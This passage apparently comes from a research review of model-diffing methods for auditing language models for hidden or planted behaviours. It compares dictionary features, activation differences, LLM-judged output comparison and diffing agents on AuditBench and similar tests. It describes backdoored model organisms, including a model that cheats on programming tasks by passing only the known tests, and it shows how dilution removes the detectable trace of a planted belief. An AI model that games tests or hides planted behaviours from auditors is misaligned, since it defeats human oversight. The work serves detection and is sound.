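The baseline was fair in that it had ten times as many prompts and saw ordinary answers to the same 20 questions used for steering. But Minder and colleagues only let it chat with the models, not have them continue raw text without chat formatting. Twenty of the 33 organisms were trained on synthetic documents, and continuing raw text was the best tool on models of that kind in *AuditBench*. The gap might have been smaller if the baseline had had that option.

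Dictionaries have not clearly beaten this method on planted changes. Delta-Crosscoder only matched it, although Kassem and colleagues point out that their method doesn't need an investigator to probe the models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents another method without a dictionary. It aims to isolate the planted behaviour by reducing the difference between two models' weights to its single strongest direction.

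### Having a language model compare the answers

An auditor can also compare two models using only their written answers. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed. They grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B gives riskier advice". They compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder. That autoencoder was trained on a third model, which processes both sets of answers, so the comparison doesn't test dictionaries trained on the two compared models' own activations.

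A judge checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often each one applied and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods scored about equally on both measures. The language model's hypotheses were more general, and the judge accepted more of them. When both methods found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the autoencoder's hypothesis referred to pipe and hyphen characters. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

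With a fixed set of prompts, an auditor sees only the differences those prompts bring out. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) instead lets an AI agent write its own prompts and follow up on the responses, for up to ten rounds. The agent is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, and it made few false reports when comparing identical models. When comparing real models, it found that Gemini 3 Flash, asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne.

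Google DeepMind also planted behaviours that appeared only under a condition, such as answering in French when the prompt was under 30 words. The investigator was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. For subtler changes, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, the investigator, which saw both models, almost always did better than one that saw only one of them. This supports diffing, since a two-space indent is odd only compared with what the model did before, but it doesn't show whether the comparison should use features.

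### Where dictionaries help and where they don't

*AuditBench* compares more tools than any of these studies, and the ones that worked best did not use internals:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the investigator chose, with a helper | 51.6% |
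| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper matters because investigators rarely used the techniques well without it. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available but a helper was not, the investigator never tried text continuation.

The sparse autoencoder tool showed the investigator the strongest features on 50 general prompts, and it gave little benefit on any type of model. Its one clear success was on a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the tool and 8 of 16 with it, because it could use features for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

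In another case, the investigator failed even though the features pointed to the right area. The model under investigation cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The tool displayed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found that tools, including ones that didn't use features, could provide good evidence without improving the investigator's final answer. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might have made better use of the same features.

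These results are evidence against dictionaries as a general aid to investigators, but they don't test feature-level diffing. The tool used activations from only the model with the planted change, so its lists also included everything the original Llama 3.3 represents on such prompts. Subtracting the original model's activations would have removed much of that.

### Are narrow model organisms too easy?

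The high scores for reading average activation differences may be due more to the model organisms than to the method, an objection that Minder and colleagues raise themselves. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever text it is given. Ordinary post-training covers thousands of subjects, so a model has no single subject to represent all the time.

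They tested the explanation by erasing the trace. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde h_B = h_B - P h_B + P h_A, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

If $\bar\delta = (0, 2)$, $h_A = (3, 1)$ and $h_B = (4, 3)$, the result is $(4, 1)$. Erasing the trace made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting. For the Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than for control directions.

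They then diluted the training data by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the investigators' scores averaged 2 or lower in every setting. In the Llama model, the belief in the false fact faded along with the trace, so part of the effect was that the model had learned less. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of the belief, which shows that a model can hold a planted belief without the conspicuous trace that had revealed it.

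Dilution affects some methods more than others. *Diff Mining* repeated the test up to the same ratio of two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning document, and its token lists outperformed the activation differences at every ratio. Even at the highest ratio, a third of the training data concerned a single subject, so the data was still far narrower than in commercial post-training.

Simple methods seem to do less well on broad training. When Minder and colleagues applied theirs to ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace of it. One reason to expect this is that averaging can cancel changes out. If training adds a vector $v$ on half of the texts and subtracts it on the other half, the average difference is zero, while a diff-SAE could represent the two changes as two features. Crosscoders and diff-SAEs did find readable features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so dictionaries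 have an advantage in this setting. But there is no known list of chat training's effects to check against, so nobody can say how many of them those features cover.

Model organisms can also be unrealistically hard. Google DeepMind's investigator examined a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman. The investigator found several true differences, including shorter answers and less formatting, but missed the assumption. Google DeepMind calls this a failure of the model organism, and suspects that many such models are slightly damaged in similar ways. That is reasonable, since an investigator is meant to report the largest differences. But real updates also change many things at once, and an auditor relying on the investigator here would have missed the planted change.

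### Changes that the outputs don't show

Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on the same Gemma model, and both missed the assumption too. They later found that the model had never stated it in its answers to their prompts. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this. A feature-level diff might help in such cases, because a representation can change on a prompt even if the answer doesn't. The choice of texts still matters, since a feature for a secret trigger may not activate on texts that lack the trigger.

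OpenAI's toxic persona feature comes closest to showing this advantage, because its activation rose before the models showed any misalignment on the test. But OpenAI had found the feature using openly misaligned models, so it gave early warning of a known problem and did not reveal a new one.

Logits can also give an early warning. Goodfire tested OLMo 2 1B at several points in reinforcement learning with one request to say something harmful. The model refused in all 50,000 samples both before training and after 5% of it, but by the end it complied once in 100 samples. When Goodfire amplified the difference in logits between the first two checkpoints, with α = 20, the model complied once in 25 samples. This revealed the coming change without a dictionary. Both warnings concern a behaviour that the researchers could also observe in a more fully trained model, and neither experiment measured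 how often the same signal appears in training runs that turn out well.
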